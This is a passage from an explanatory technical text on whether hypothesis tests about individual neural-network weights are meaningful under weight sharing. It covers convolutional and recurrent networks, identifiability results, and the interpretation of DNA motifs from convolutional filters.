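All five pixels have the same effect, s = w₁ + w₂ + w₃, so they are all irrelevant if s is zero and all relevant otherwise. No setting of the weights makes pixel 3 alone irrelevant, so we cannot express the hypothesis that only this pixel is irrelevant as a condition on the weights.

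Suppose that the true outcome is x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅ plus noise, and that the pixels are independent with mean zero and equal variance. The network fits best when s is the average of the true effects (1, 1, 0, 1 and 1), which is 0.8. With enough data, a test of s = 0 will almost always reject, so anyone who reads it as a test of pixel 3, whose true effect is 0, will almost always make a Type I error.

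Networks that classify images often combine positions in a similar way. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) describes global pooling, which replaces each filter's outputs across the image with their average or maximum. The average differs from the sum above only by a constant factor. Without wrap-around, the border pixels have different effects, but in a linear network with one filter, all the interior pixels still have the same effect.

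### Nonlinear units, more layers and a dense layer

Most convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function to each filter output, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In the first example, ReLU changes nothing if all pixel values are zero or above, because the filter (1, 2, 1) then gives no negative outputs. But pixel values can become negative if a researcher subtracts the average brightness, and the cancellation can then fail. For the pixels (−3, 0, 0, 0, 0), the final output is 0. Raising pixel 3 to 1 makes the filter outputs −2, 2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 1, so the final output is −1.

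Pixel 3 is now irrelevant at every possible input only if v₁w₃, v₂w₂ and v₃w₁ are all zero. Achour and colleagues note that a convolutional layer with a nonzero filter has full rank, which here means that its three outputs can take any combination of values. Some inputs therefore make only h₁ positive, and for those inputs the effect of pixel 3 is v₁w₃ alone. The same argument applies to the other two outputs.

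Each product is zero if either of its factors is zero. This gives eight possible sets of zero restrictions instead of one, and in every case the network can use at most two of the other four pixels. With several filters the network has more freedom, but different filters can cancel each other out, as hidden units can in a fully connected network.

Adding layers increases the number of routes from a pixel to the output. In a linear network, a pixel's effect on the output is the sum of the contributions from all its routes, and each contribution is the product of one weight from every layer. The middle pixel of the five has three routes. In a network with ten layers and filters of length three, which reduces 21 pixels to one output, the middle pixel has 8,953 routes. With ReLU between the layers, the input determines which routes are active.

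A dense layer with a separate weight for each position restores part of the correspondence between pixels and weights. Suppose the row has nine pixels, so the filter gives seven outputs, and each output hᵢ has its own readout weight vᵢ. Pixel 5 enters only h₃, h₄ and h₅. Setting v₃, v₄ and v₅ to zero disconnects it, while the other eight pixels can still reach the final output through h₁, h₂, h₆ and h₇. These zeros are sufficient to make pixel 5 irrelevant but not necessary, since its effects through the three outputs can also cancel. In a deeper network, each output that reaches the dense layer depends on a larger patch of the image, so the restriction usually applies to a region instead of a single pixel.

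### Channels keep their own weights

The correspondence is much stronger for a quantity measured at every position. If each of the five pixels has a red and a green value, the first output becomes

h₁ = (r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + r₃R₃) + (g₁G₁ + g₂G₂ + g₃G₃)

where r₁ to r₃ are the filter's red weights and g₁ to g₃ its green ones. The filter reuses all six weights at every position, but the red weights never multiply a green value. Setting them to zero removes red from the whole row and leaves green unchanged.

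Setting the red weights to zero has the same effect as setting all the red values to zero, whatever happens in the later layers. So if a network's predictions don't depend on red, its red weights can be set to zero without changing those predictions. This argument fails for pixel 3, because no setting of a shared filter has the same effect as setting one pixel to zero. That obstacle to Dinh and Ho's group lasso proof doesn't arise for channels.

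In the five-pixel network without wrap-around, if red is irrelevant and the readout isn't zero, the red weights must all be zero, because the product of two nonzero polynomials is never zero. Cancellation can therefore remove the effect of a single pixel but not of a whole channel. With several filters, or with wrap-around and summed outputs, a whole channel can cancel too. For example, the red weights (1, −2, 1) in the linear wrap-around network sum to zero, so red has no effect. Testing channels therefore involves much the same difficulties as testing inputs in a fully connected network, though it checks more broadly whether red matters anywhere in the image.

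In *Forecasting Health and Wellbeing for Shift Workers*, Yu, Itoh and colleagues (2021) use a convolution in which every feature keeps its own weights. They collected 241 days of data from ten nurses and four doctors at a Japanese hospital, using wristwatches and questionnaires. Their network predicts the next day's alertness, happiness, energy, health and stress from a list of features such as sleep regularity and step count. Its first layer has 32 filters, each as long as the list. A filter of that length fits in only one place, so it works like a fully connected layer across the features instead of sliding from one to another.

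Yu and colleagues averaged each feature's weights over the 32 filters to judge its importance. The correspondence justifies looking at these weights, but the average is a poor summary. Weights of 2 and −2 average to zero even if the feature has a strong effect through both filters, and the average leaves out the later layers. They also tested how strongly each feature correlated with the layer's output. A feature with zero weight can still correlate strongly with the output if it varies with a feature that has a large weight. Their analysis suggested that sleep regularity, sleep efficiency and work shifts were among the important features, but they did not test the weights themselves.

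### A separate filter at each position

A locally connected layer keeps the small windows of a convolution but drops weight sharing. In the five-pixel example, it has nine weights instead of three:

h₁ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃

h₂ = b₁x₂ + b₂x₃ + b₃x₄

h₃ = c₁x₃ + c₂x₄ + c₃x₅

The weights a₃, b₂ and c₁ multiply pixel 3 and no other pixel. Setting all three to zero removes pixel 3 and leaves every other connection in place, so the correspondence between pixels and weights is again the same as in a fully connected layer.

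Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, measured the loss in accuracy. They trained pairs of networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects). The networks in each pair differed only in whether their three convolutional layers shared weights. Some networks were trained on images shifted randomly by up to a set percentage of the width and height. The table gives median accuracy over five runs on images left out of training, both in their original positions and shifted by up to 25%.

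| Dataset and training shift | Original images: shared | Original images: separate | Shifted images: shared | Shifted images: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 99.1% | 98.8% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| MNIST, up to 30% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 67.1% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 20% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 65.3% |

Ott and colleagues conclude that networks with separate filters can match those with shared filters if the training images include enough shifts. Their results on digits support this, but their results on CIFAR-10 photographs don't. Shifting the training photographs improved both networks, yet the gap between them on the original images grew from 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

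In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) analyse a nonlinear version of the wrap-around network with summed outputs. They generate data from a network with a shared filter, then train networks with and without sharing to reproduce it. When the positions are independent, both networks follow the same learning curve, but the one with separate filters needs P times as many examples, where P is the number of positions, because each example corrects the shared filter P times and each separate filter only once. A test of the separate weights would therefore use less information about each weight and probably have less power.

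Correlated positions, which are normal in images, complicate this result. When Mori and Weber tuned the learning rate for each network, separate filters gave lower error in short training runs and shared filters in long ones. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) reports a similar late advantage for sharing in an experiment with artificial languages. Networks with and without sharing improved together at first, but the locally connected ones, which don't share weights, then needed more training to learn the deeper levels of structure. Small windows also have benefits that don't depend on sharing. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) takes a theoretical account of how convolutional networks avoid overfitting, extends it to networks without sharing, and identifies the sparse connections as essential.

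Some methods keep separate weights but encourage them to become similar. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) adds a penalty that led a fully connected network to learn convolution-like filters on CIFAR-10. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) describes work by Pogodin and colleagues (2021), who coordinated separate filters through a training phase modelled on sleep and came close to the performance of convolutional networks. Each pixel still has its own weights in these designs, but a valid test would have to account for the fact that those weights also depend on what the network learned at other positions.

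Shifting the training images has a similar effect without any penalty. Ott and colleagues found that filters at different positions grew more alike when they shifted the MNIST training images, and less alike when they did not. But a hypothesis about pixel 3 requires that pixel to represent the same thing in every image, and shifting prevents this, so separate filters are most useful for testing when the images are already aligned. They also swapped two quarters of each MNIST test image. The network with shared filters still classified nearly half of the images correctly, while the one with separate filters did nearly 20% worse, which suggests that it relied more on position. Ott and colleagues propose face recognition and biomedical imaging as suitable uses for separate filters.

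## A small recurrent network worked by hand

A convolution multiplies each input by a shared weight once per window. A recurrent network also multiplies its own earlier results, so an early input passes through the same weight many times before it reaches the output. The smallest example has one hidden unit and no nonlinear function:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

f = c·h_T

The state starts at zero, and the network gives its output after reading T inputs. With three inputs, substituting each state into the next gives

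f = ca²b·x₁ + cab·x₂ + cb·x₃

In general, the effect of xₜ is c·a^(T−t)·b. If a = 0.5, b = 2 and c = 1, the three effects are 0.5, 1 and 2.

### One weight controls all forgetting

If the network uses x₃, neither b nor c is zero, so x₁'s coefficient, ca²b, can be zero only if a is zero. But then x₂'s coefficient, cab, is also zero, so x₁ can be irrelevant only if x₂ is too. The network can therefore use all three inputs, only x₃, or none.

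The square of the middle effect must also equal the product of the other two. Suppose the true outcome is x₂ + x₃ plus noise, and the inputs are independent with mean zero and equal variance. The true effects (0, 1 and 1) do not satisfy this equation, so the network can only approximate them. The best fit has a ≈ 0.56 and effects of about 0.34, 0.62 and 1.11. Treating a test of a = 0 as a test of whether x₁ has an effect would therefore lead to the same Type I error as in the wrap-around convolution.

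Training mixes the time steps as well. For the loss L = ½(f − y)², the gradient for a is

∂L/∂a = (f − y)·c·(a·h₁ + h₂)

The term a·h₁ comes from step 2, where a multiplied h₁, and its factor of a comes from passing that result through step 3. The term h₂ comes from step 3. For a longer sequence, the bracket becomes the sum of a^(T−t)·hₜ₋₁ over all steps from 2 to T. If steps 2 and 3 had separate copies of a, the gradient would be (f − y)·c·a₃·h₁ for a₂ and (f − y)·c·h₂ for a₃. The gradient for b is also a sum, (f − y)·c·(a²x₁ + ax₂ + x₃). Training on an example in which only x₁ is nonzero therefore changes b, which also changes how x₂ and x₃ affect the output.

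Giving each step its own input weight would restore the correspondence, as separate filters would in a convolution, even if *a* remained shared. But the network would then accept only sequences of a fixed length.

### Two units that remember the previous input

With more hidden units, the weights become matrices:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

f = C·h_T

An input k steps before the end (lag k) has the effect C·Aᵏ·B. Two units are enough to build a network that uses only the previous input. Unit 1 stores the current input, unit 2 copies what unit 1 held one step earlier, and the output is unit 2's value. With three inputs, f = x₂. The single-unit network could not do this. The zeros in the matrices make the mechanism easy to see.

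However, the zeros depend on the axes chosen for the hidden state. The two hidden values are coordinates of a point in a plane, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a second set of weights.

| | Original weights | Rotated weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, first row | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| A, second row | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 1)/√2 |
| Effect at lag 0, CB | 0 | 0 |
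| Effect at lag 1, CAB | 1 | 1 |
| Effect at lag 2, CA²B | 0 | 0 |

The rotated network has no zero weight, yet it gives the same output for every sequence. Rotation is only one example. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing A with QAQ⁻¹, B with QB and C with CQ⁻¹ leaves each effect unchanged:

(CQ⁻¹)(QAᵏQ⁻¹)(QB) = CAᵏB

With n hidden units, Q contains n² numbers. In the two-unit network Q contains four, so four of the eight dimensions in which the weights can vary do not affect the output. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, note that in linear systems this is the only ambiguity, apart from degenerate cases.

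A hypothesis about the input at one moment still has a definite meaning. For example, the last input is irrelevant exactly when CB = 0, and whether that holds doesn't depend on Q. But this equation combines weights from B and C, just as the equation for the middle pixel combined a filter with its readout, and it doesn't require any group of weights to be zero.

Input variables such as humidity keep a zero restriction, because each has its own column in B. As in DeepIn, multiplying by Q doesn't change whether a column is zero. If humidity's column is zero, humidity is irrelevant. Irrelevance guarantees a zero column only if the output depends, at some lag, on every direction in the hidden state. The one-step memory meets this condition, because its output depends on unit 2 through C and on unit 1 through CA. If unit 1 never affected the output, humidity could have a large weight into unit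 1 and still have no effect on the output.

### What tanh units fix

Most recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function such as tanh at each step, and a rotation then usually changes what the network computes. If we add tanh to both versions of the one-step memory and feed them the sequence 0, 1, x₃, the original network gives 0.64 whatever x₃ is. The rotated one gives 0.77 if x₃ is 0 and 0.54 if x₃ is 1, so its output now depends on the last input.

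Albertini and Sontag explain the reason with a single unit. In the linear function c·b·x, only the product cb matters, so b = 2 and c = 1 give the same function as b = 1 and c = 2. For small inputs, c·tanh(bx) is approximately cbx − cb³x³/3. The function therefore determines both cb and cb³, and their ratio is b². The only remaining freedom is to flip the signs of b and c together.

Their companion paper, *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, proves the general result for networks that move in steps. Suppose two tanh networks give the same outputs for all input sequences. They must then have the same number of hidden units and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips, if both meet these conditions:

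- The network has no biases, and its state starts at zero.
- Every hidden unit has a nonzero weight to at least one output.
- Every hidden unit has a nonzero weight from at least one input variable, and no two units have input weights that are identical or exact opposites.
- Inputs can steer the linear version of the network into any hidden state, a property known as controllability.

The theorem also covers other odd, smooth functions that flatten out far from zero, if infinitely many of their derivatives at zero are nonzero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the conditions with probability one.

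A hypothesis of irrelevance, however, often concerns the exceptions. The one-step memory fails two conditions in its original form, since unit 2 receives no input directly and unit 1 doesn't feed the output. This is no accident. If all inputs before the last are zero, the state stays at zero until the final step, and the output is

f = c₁·tanh(b₁x_T) + … + cₙ·tanh(bₙx_T)

A lemma in the same paper implies that this sum can't be zero for every x_T when the conditions hold. Every network that the theorem covers therefore uses its last input, so the hypothesis that the last reading has no effect, which a researcher might test, is false for all of them.

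Applying the lemma to the slopes of the same sum shows that if the output does not depend on humidity, every humidity weight must be zero. Within this class of networks, an input variable is therefore irrelevant exactly when every weight in its column is zero.

For earlier inputs, Albertini and Sontag derive a product over time steps. The slope of the output with respect to x₁ in a basic tanh network is

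C·S_T·A·S_T₋₁·A · … · S₂·A·S₁·B

where Sₜ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the tanh functions at step t. Those slopes depend on the inputs, so x₁ is irrelevant only if the product is zero for every sequence. When all inputs are zero, all the slopes equal 1 and the product reduces to the linear effect. The linear equation is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In the rotated tanh network CB is still zero, although x₃ matters.

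Even when the weights are identifiable in principle, data may barely distinguish one set of weights from another. The functions tanh(0.1x) and 2·tanh(0.05x) have different weights, but they differ by at most about 0.25% for x between −1 and 1. Networks whose units stay in the nearly straight part of the tanh curve therefore keep much of the ambiguity of linear networks in practice.

### What the gates of an LSTM add

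An LSTM, the type of recurrent network to which researchers have applied group lasso, uses gates to control its memory. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state. At each step the network updates a memory cell:

cellₜ = forgetₜ × cellₜ₋₁ + inputₜ × candidateₜ

hₜ = outputₜ × tanh(cellₜ)

The forget gate sets how much old memory to keep, the input gate how much of the new candidate value to add, and the output gate how much of the result to output. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, point out that four matrices now replace A, one for each gate and one for the candidate. Four more replace B. To remove humidity, a researcher must therefore set its column to zero in all four input matrices. Checking only the candidate's matrix would miss a variable that acts by opening or closing a gate.

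In the single-unit network, the effect of x₁ fades by the same factor a at every step. In an LSTM, that factor is the forget gate, which depends on later inputs, so no single number describes the effect of x₁ across sequences. For example, a large x₂ can push the gate close to 0 and almost erase x₁, while a small x₂ preserves it.

Albertini and Sontag's theorem doesn't cover LSTMs. Reordering an LSTM's memory cells still leaves its function unchanged if all the matrices follow the same order. A cell's sign can also flip if its candidate weights and all weights applied to its hidden value flip too. There may be other ambiguities.

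### Many networks trained on one task

The theorem concerns networks that compute exactly the same function. Networks trained separately on the same task usually don't, because their outputs only have to match approximately, and only on inputs like those in training.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analyse a linear network that receives one number and must reproduce it after a delay. The task imposes a single equation on all the weights, which is that the input's effect on the output at that delay must equal 1. One solution holds the number steady in a single direction of the hidden state. Another passes it along a chain of units, like a longer version of the one-step memory, so that it reaches the output at the right moment. The steady solution needs small weights and the chain needs little activity,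 but chains are more sensitive to noise.

Both solutions use an input at the required lag. The steady network also responds to inputs at other lags, while the chain hardly does. The training data contain no inputs at those lags, so they don't determine whether the trained network responds to them. That depends on the training method, which in this task favours the steady solution when the weights start small.

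Huang and colleagues measured such differences on a large scale. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks: remembering binary signals, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For most settings they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, stopping when each reached the same level of error. They then compared the networks in three ways:

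- For weights, they measured the distance between recurrent matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each hidden state evolves and compared the rules, allowing for rotation and reflection.
- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the sequence or the delay and measured how much the error varied between networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
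|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Further apart | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Further apart | Further apart |
| Larger network | More alike | Closer | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | Closer | More alike |

Feature learning means that training changes the network's internal representation of the data. Its opposite is lazy learning, in which the distribution of the weights after training barely differs from the initial one (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026, *Lecture notes*).

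The first two rows matter most for tests on weights. Harder tasks made the networks compute in more similar ways while their recurrent matrices moved further apart, so a difference in weights is poor evidence of a difference in computation. The weight measure somewhat exaggerates the differences in weights. It allows for reordering units but not for flipping their signs, so it can be above zero for two networks with identical outputs. In the tanh version of the one-step memory, flipping the sign of unit 1 produces a distance of √2. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their starting values, which alone can increase the distances between networks.

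*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, also reports that recurrent weights differ widely between networks trained on the same task, but that their fixed points, the states in which a network can remain at rest, are arranged in the same way. This similarity may partly result from how people train networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains new networks while penalizing activity similar to that of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved the same tasks without using fixed points to store information, and sometimes did better under difficult conditions outside the training data.

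Trained networks can also differ without any special method. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks trained with identical settings, and unfamiliar inputs revealed further differences. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found something similar in networks that switch between rhythms, and recommended repeating the training to separate robust mechanisms from those that arise by chance in one run. However, repeated training describes a population of networks, and *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) notes that none of Huang and colleagues' three measures is defined for a single network.

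Some weights in a network may also matter on one task and hardly at all on another. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) rotated the recurrent matrices of trained tanh networks into coordinates that separate the main patterns of activity from the one-way connections between them. Dräger then set groups of those connections to zero, rotated the matrices back and ran the networks without retraining them.

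In a network that had learned to repeat a sequence of binary symbols, removing the connections among the weaker patterns left accuracy at 100%. Removing the connections from the weaker patterns to the dominant ones reduced accuracy to about 64%, where guessing would give 50%. But in networks that generated sine waves, removing the connections among the weaker patterns raised the error from 0.4% of the target's variance to more than 200%.

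A group of connections can therefore be nonzero and still make no visible difference on the inputs a researcher has. The groups Dräger removed are combinations of the original weights, so no individual weight has to be close to zero. The experiments used small networks and few training runs, and Dräger acknowledges that the connections that made no visible difference may lie in directions the network rarely uses.

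### What sharing over time does to learned features

A recurrent network unrolled in time looks like a deep network with one layer per time step. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use this resemblance to isolate the effect of weight sharing. They compare two networks that differ only in whether the hidden weights are the same at every step, and describe the trained networks in the limit of very many hidden units.

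In the first setting, the input arrives at the first step and the target applies only to the last. The strength of the learning signal is the squared size of the target relative to the scale of the initial weights. Below a threshold strength, the two networks develop the same representations. Above it, the recurrent network's hidden states at different steps begin to point in similar directions, while the deep network's stay unrelated. Both networks still make similar predictions, because the predictions depend only on the last step.

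Weight sharing has a larger effect when the target is a sequence. Bauer and colleagues trained both networks to produce a sine wave but gave them the correct value at only some time steps. After seeing a few values, the recurrent network filled in the missing steps, because what it learned at one step shaped its output at the others. The deep network's output fell back towards zero wherever it had no target, although that network can represent every function that the recurrent one can.

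A direction in the hidden state can keep a stable meaning over time, which makes a learned feature easier to follow. But the network's output at a given moment may reflect evidence from other moments, so it is less informative about that moment's relevance. The mathematics covers nonlinear networks, but the detailed analysis uses linear ones. The sine-wave experiment has a single input pattern and varies when the network receives targets rather than when inputs matter.

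### Splitting the recurrence into pairs

Cai and colleagues make the recurrence easier to interpret with ParaRNN, which replaces one large recurrent network with many small ones, usually of two hidden units each. The small networks receive the same inputs but don't exchange information over time, and a final layer combines their states. With two units per network, A has 2-by-2 blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

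The argument for pairs relies on the change of coordinates. Cai and colleagues prove that suitable coordinates can bring almost any recurrent matrix into this form, and that the rest can be approximated arbitrarily closely by matrices that allow it. Single units are not enough, because they can't produce oscillations. In a simulation, the prediction error fell substantially when the small networks grew from one unit to two and changed little after that.

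Without a nonlinear function, each pair typically produces one of two patterns. The effect of an input either decays by a constant factor at each step, as in the single-unit network with a = 0.5, or follows a damped wave, shrinking by a factor γ and turning through an angle θ at each step. These factors and angles don't depend on the coordinates of the hidden state, so they are better to interpret than individual entries of A.

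The simpler structure lost little accuracy. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time in scrambled order, ParaRNN classified 93.9% correctly, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary recurrent network. On small colour photographs read pixel by pixel, ParaRNN classified 36.4% correctly and the ordinary network 31.8%. Part of the gain may come from the additional layer that combines the small networks. An LSTM built the same way had an accuracy within one percentage point of the ordinary LSTM's on all four classification tasks.

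The two patterns still don't give each moment its own weights. In a pair with γ = 0.9 and θ = 45°, where the input enters the first unit and the output is taken from that unit, the effect at lag k is 0.9ᵏ·cos(45°·k). This gives 1, 0.64, 0 and −0.52 for lags 0 to 3. The input two steps back has no effect on the output, although all four recurrent weights are 0.64 or −0.64. The hypothesis that this input has no effect therefore becomes the hypothesis that θ = 45°.

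That is easier to interpret than an equation in a large matrix, but it holds exactly only in the linear case. With tanh units, the slopes vary with the inputs and can speed up the decay or disturb the wave. Cai and colleagues prove bounds on the prediction error of ParaRNN, but those bounds don't provide the sampling distribution of the estimated angle, which a p-value for θ = 45° would require.

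## Reading DNA motifs from the filters of a convolutional network

With weight sharing, a pixel or time step has no weights of its own, but a single filter may still come to represent a DNA motif. Biologists use this idea to study transcription factors, the proteins that bind to DNA and control gene activity. They train a network to predict where these proteins bind, convert each first-layer filter into a motif, and check whether it resembles a known motif.

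### From a filter to a motif

The code that turns each DNA letter into a 1 and three 0s is called one-hot encoding. A filter that spans 19 letters has 19 columns of four weights. The zeros remove three weights from each column, so the filter's response is the sum of one weight per column. Here is a filter that spans three letters:

| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
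| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its response is 6 to CAC, 4 to CAT and 0 to GGG.

Different filter weights can give the same responses. Adding 5 to all four weights in a column and subtracting 5 from the bias leaves the responses unchanged, except where the filter overlaps padding at the ends of the sequence. The letter at a column's position therefore has no effect on the response when the column's four weights are equal, even if they aren't zero.

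A motif is usually written as a table of probabilities, because a transcription factor tolerates some variation in the letters it binds to. Researchers often obtain these probabilities from the sequences that activate a filter. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, did so in four steps:

1. Slide the filter along every test sequence and find its strongest response in each.
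2. Discard sequences in which that response is below 70% of the highest the filter could give.
3. Cut out the stretch of DNA behind each remaining response and line up the stretches.
4. Calculate how often each letter occurs in each column.

The motif depends on the data as well as the weights. Suppose a wide filter responds only to CAC and ignores the letters around it. If CAC is usually followed by GTG in the test sequences, the motif will look like CACGTG, even though the weights contain only CAC. The motif also depends on the cutoff. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016), a software package that helped establish the method, used half of the filter's maximum instead of 70%.

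### Comparing the motif with a database

*Quantifying similarity between motifs* (Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2007) introduced Tomtom, a program that measures whether two motifs are more alike than chance would explain. Tomtom compares the motifs column by column. One available measure is the distance between the letter probabilities, so columns of (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) are 0.14 apart. Tomtom then adds up the scores of the aligned columns. Since one motif may start earlier than the other or lie on the opposite strand of the DNA, the program tries every alignment in both directions.

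To find which totals are unusual, Tomtom compares each column of the new motif with every column in the database. From these scores it calculates how the total would vary by chance, which gives a p-value for each alignment. It keeps the smallest p-value and corrects it for the number of alignments. It then multiplies the result by the number of motifs in the database to get the E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance. For example, if the smallest p-value over 40 alignments is 0.0001, the corrected p-value is about 0.004. In a database of 500 motifs, the E-value is 2, which is no evidence of a real match.

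Gupta and colleagues checked these p-values by shuffling the columns of 292 known motifs and searching for matches among them. Over 1,000 searches, the p-values were rarely wrong by more than a factor of two. Tomtom is therefore a reasonably accurate test of whether two motifs resemble each other more than expected by chance. The test doesn't involve the network's predictions or the outcome, so a significant match doesn't show that a motif is relevant to either.

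Kelley and colleagues used Tomtom to compare known motifs with the 300 first-layer filters of a network that predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins in 164 types of cell. They found a match for 45% of the filters. Some of the others responded to general properties of the sequence, such as a high share of the letters G and C. Twelve filters responded to overlapping parts and variants of a single 19-letter motif, that of the protein CTCF, so motifs and filters did not correspond one to one even in this early example.

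### Equal accuracy with different filters

Koo and Eddy wanted to know when a filter contains a whole motif. Nobody knows for certain which motifs matter in real DNA, so they generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters. In each one they planted one to five motifs, drawn from those of 12 transcription factors. The network had to predict whether each factor's motif was present.

All the networks in the main comparison had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide, followed by 128 second-layer filters and a fully connected layer. They differed only in max-pooling, which divides a filter's responses into windows and keeps the largest response in each. CNN-2, for instance, used windows of two positions after the first layer, while CNN-1 had no pooling there. Koo and Eddy adjusted the pooling after the second layer so that the fully connected layer always received the same number of inputs.

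The match figures in the table are averages over five training runs and include only matches with an E-value below 0.1. Accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a sequence with a factor's motif than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Network | AUROC | Filters matching any motif in the database | Filters matching a planted motif |
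|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| CNN-2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| CNN-4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| CNN-10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| CNN-25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| CNN-50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| CNN-100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

CNN-1 and CNN-25 were almost equally accurate, but nearly all of CNN-25's filters matched a planted motif and almost none of CNN-1's did. Koo and Eddy call CNN-25's filters localist because each contains a whole motif, and CNN-1's distributed because the information about a motif is spread over several filters. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't indicate which kind of filters it has.

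Database matches can be misleading, as the results for CNN-2 show. Across five runs with 30 filters each, 36 of the 150 filters matched a motif in the database, but only one matched a motif that Koo and Eddy had planted. At an E-value of 0.1, chance alone could produce about 15 matches among 150 filters. Fragments of planted motifs may account for some of the others, since a few letters can resemble part of an unrelated motif.

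The test would also have had almost no power. CNN-2 detected the planted motifs well, so it must have used information about them, but a search of its first-layer filters would have missed nearly all of them. With CNN-25, 147 of the 148 filters that matched a motif matched a planted one. That result is encouraging, but every planted motif affected one of the outcomes, so the experiment couldn't show whether CNN-25's filters would also pick up motifs that are common but irrelevant.

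### How pooling shapes the filters

Koo and Eddy illustrate the difference with an example in which one filter responds to CAC and another to GTG. The network has to distinguish CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC followed by three arbitrary letters and then GTG. With pooling windows of three positions, a second-layer filter can still detect which fragment came first and roughly how far apart they are. With windows of 20, it can detect only that both fragments occurred in the same stretch, so it can't distinguish the three patterns.

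The size of the pooling windows affects what the first layer learns, because training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the error. If the second layer can assemble whole motifs from fragments, the error becomes small while the first-layer filters still contain only fragments. The gradients then shrink, and those filters change little afterwards. Large pooling windows prevent the second layer from assembling the fragments, so the error stays high and the gradients keep changing the first-layer filters until they contain enough of each motif to lower the error.

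Koo and Eddy tested this explanation by changing other parts of the design.

| First-layer filter width | Pooling after the first layer | Other change | AUROC | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Windows of 2 | Second-layer filters one position wide instead of five | 0.969 | 74.7% |
| 19 | Windows of 50, moved two positions at a time | None | 0.921 | 89.3% |
| 9 | Windows of 4 | None | 0.954 | 3.3% |
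| 9 | Windows of 25 | None | 0.958 | 98.0% |
| 3 | Windows of 2 | None | 0.968 | 0% |
| 3 | Windows of 50 | None | 0.648 | 0% |

The first row is especially useful because it keeps CNN-2's small pooling windows. Its second-layer filters are only one position wide, so they can't combine neighbouring fragments, and whole motifs appeared in the first layer. In the second row, the overlapping windows pass on as many numbers as CNN-2's do, but each number could come from any of 50 positions. Whole motifs appeared here too, so whether the first layer learns them depends on how precisely the next layer can locate a fragment.

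The last two rows fit this explanation. Their filters are three letters wide, which is too short for most of the planted motifs. With small windows the network assembled the motifs in later layers and was very accurate, but with large windows it couldn't assemble them, and its accuracy fell to 0.648.

The whole motifs should therefore appear in a later layer of the networks with distributed filters. Koo and Eddy confirmed this in CNN-1, where they could trace each second-layer response to an exact stretch of DNA because the network has no early pooling. In the second layer, 84.7% of filters matched a planted motif, compared with 0.7% in the first. When they inserted another convolutional layer without pooling, most matches were in the third layer, the last before the large pooling windows. There, 89.1% of filters matched a motif, compared with 0% in the first layer and 0.6% in the second.

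The layers whose weights represent a motif therefore depend on the network's design. In CNN-25, a researcher with a hypothesis about a motif can look at one first-layer filter. In CNN-1, the researcher would need to look at a second-layer filter and all the first-layer filters that supply the motif's fragments, and those fragments may also contribute to other motifs.

When Koo and Eddy increased the number of first-layer filters in CNN-25 from 30 to 120, the share that matched a planted motif fell from 98.0% to 88.7%. They suggest that the filters with the most favorable starting weights learned the motifs first, leaving too little error to train the rest. The number of filters that match a motif is a poor measure of its importance. The planted motifs were equally common, but some matched more filters than others, probably because they were easier to learn.

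### The same comparison on real DNA

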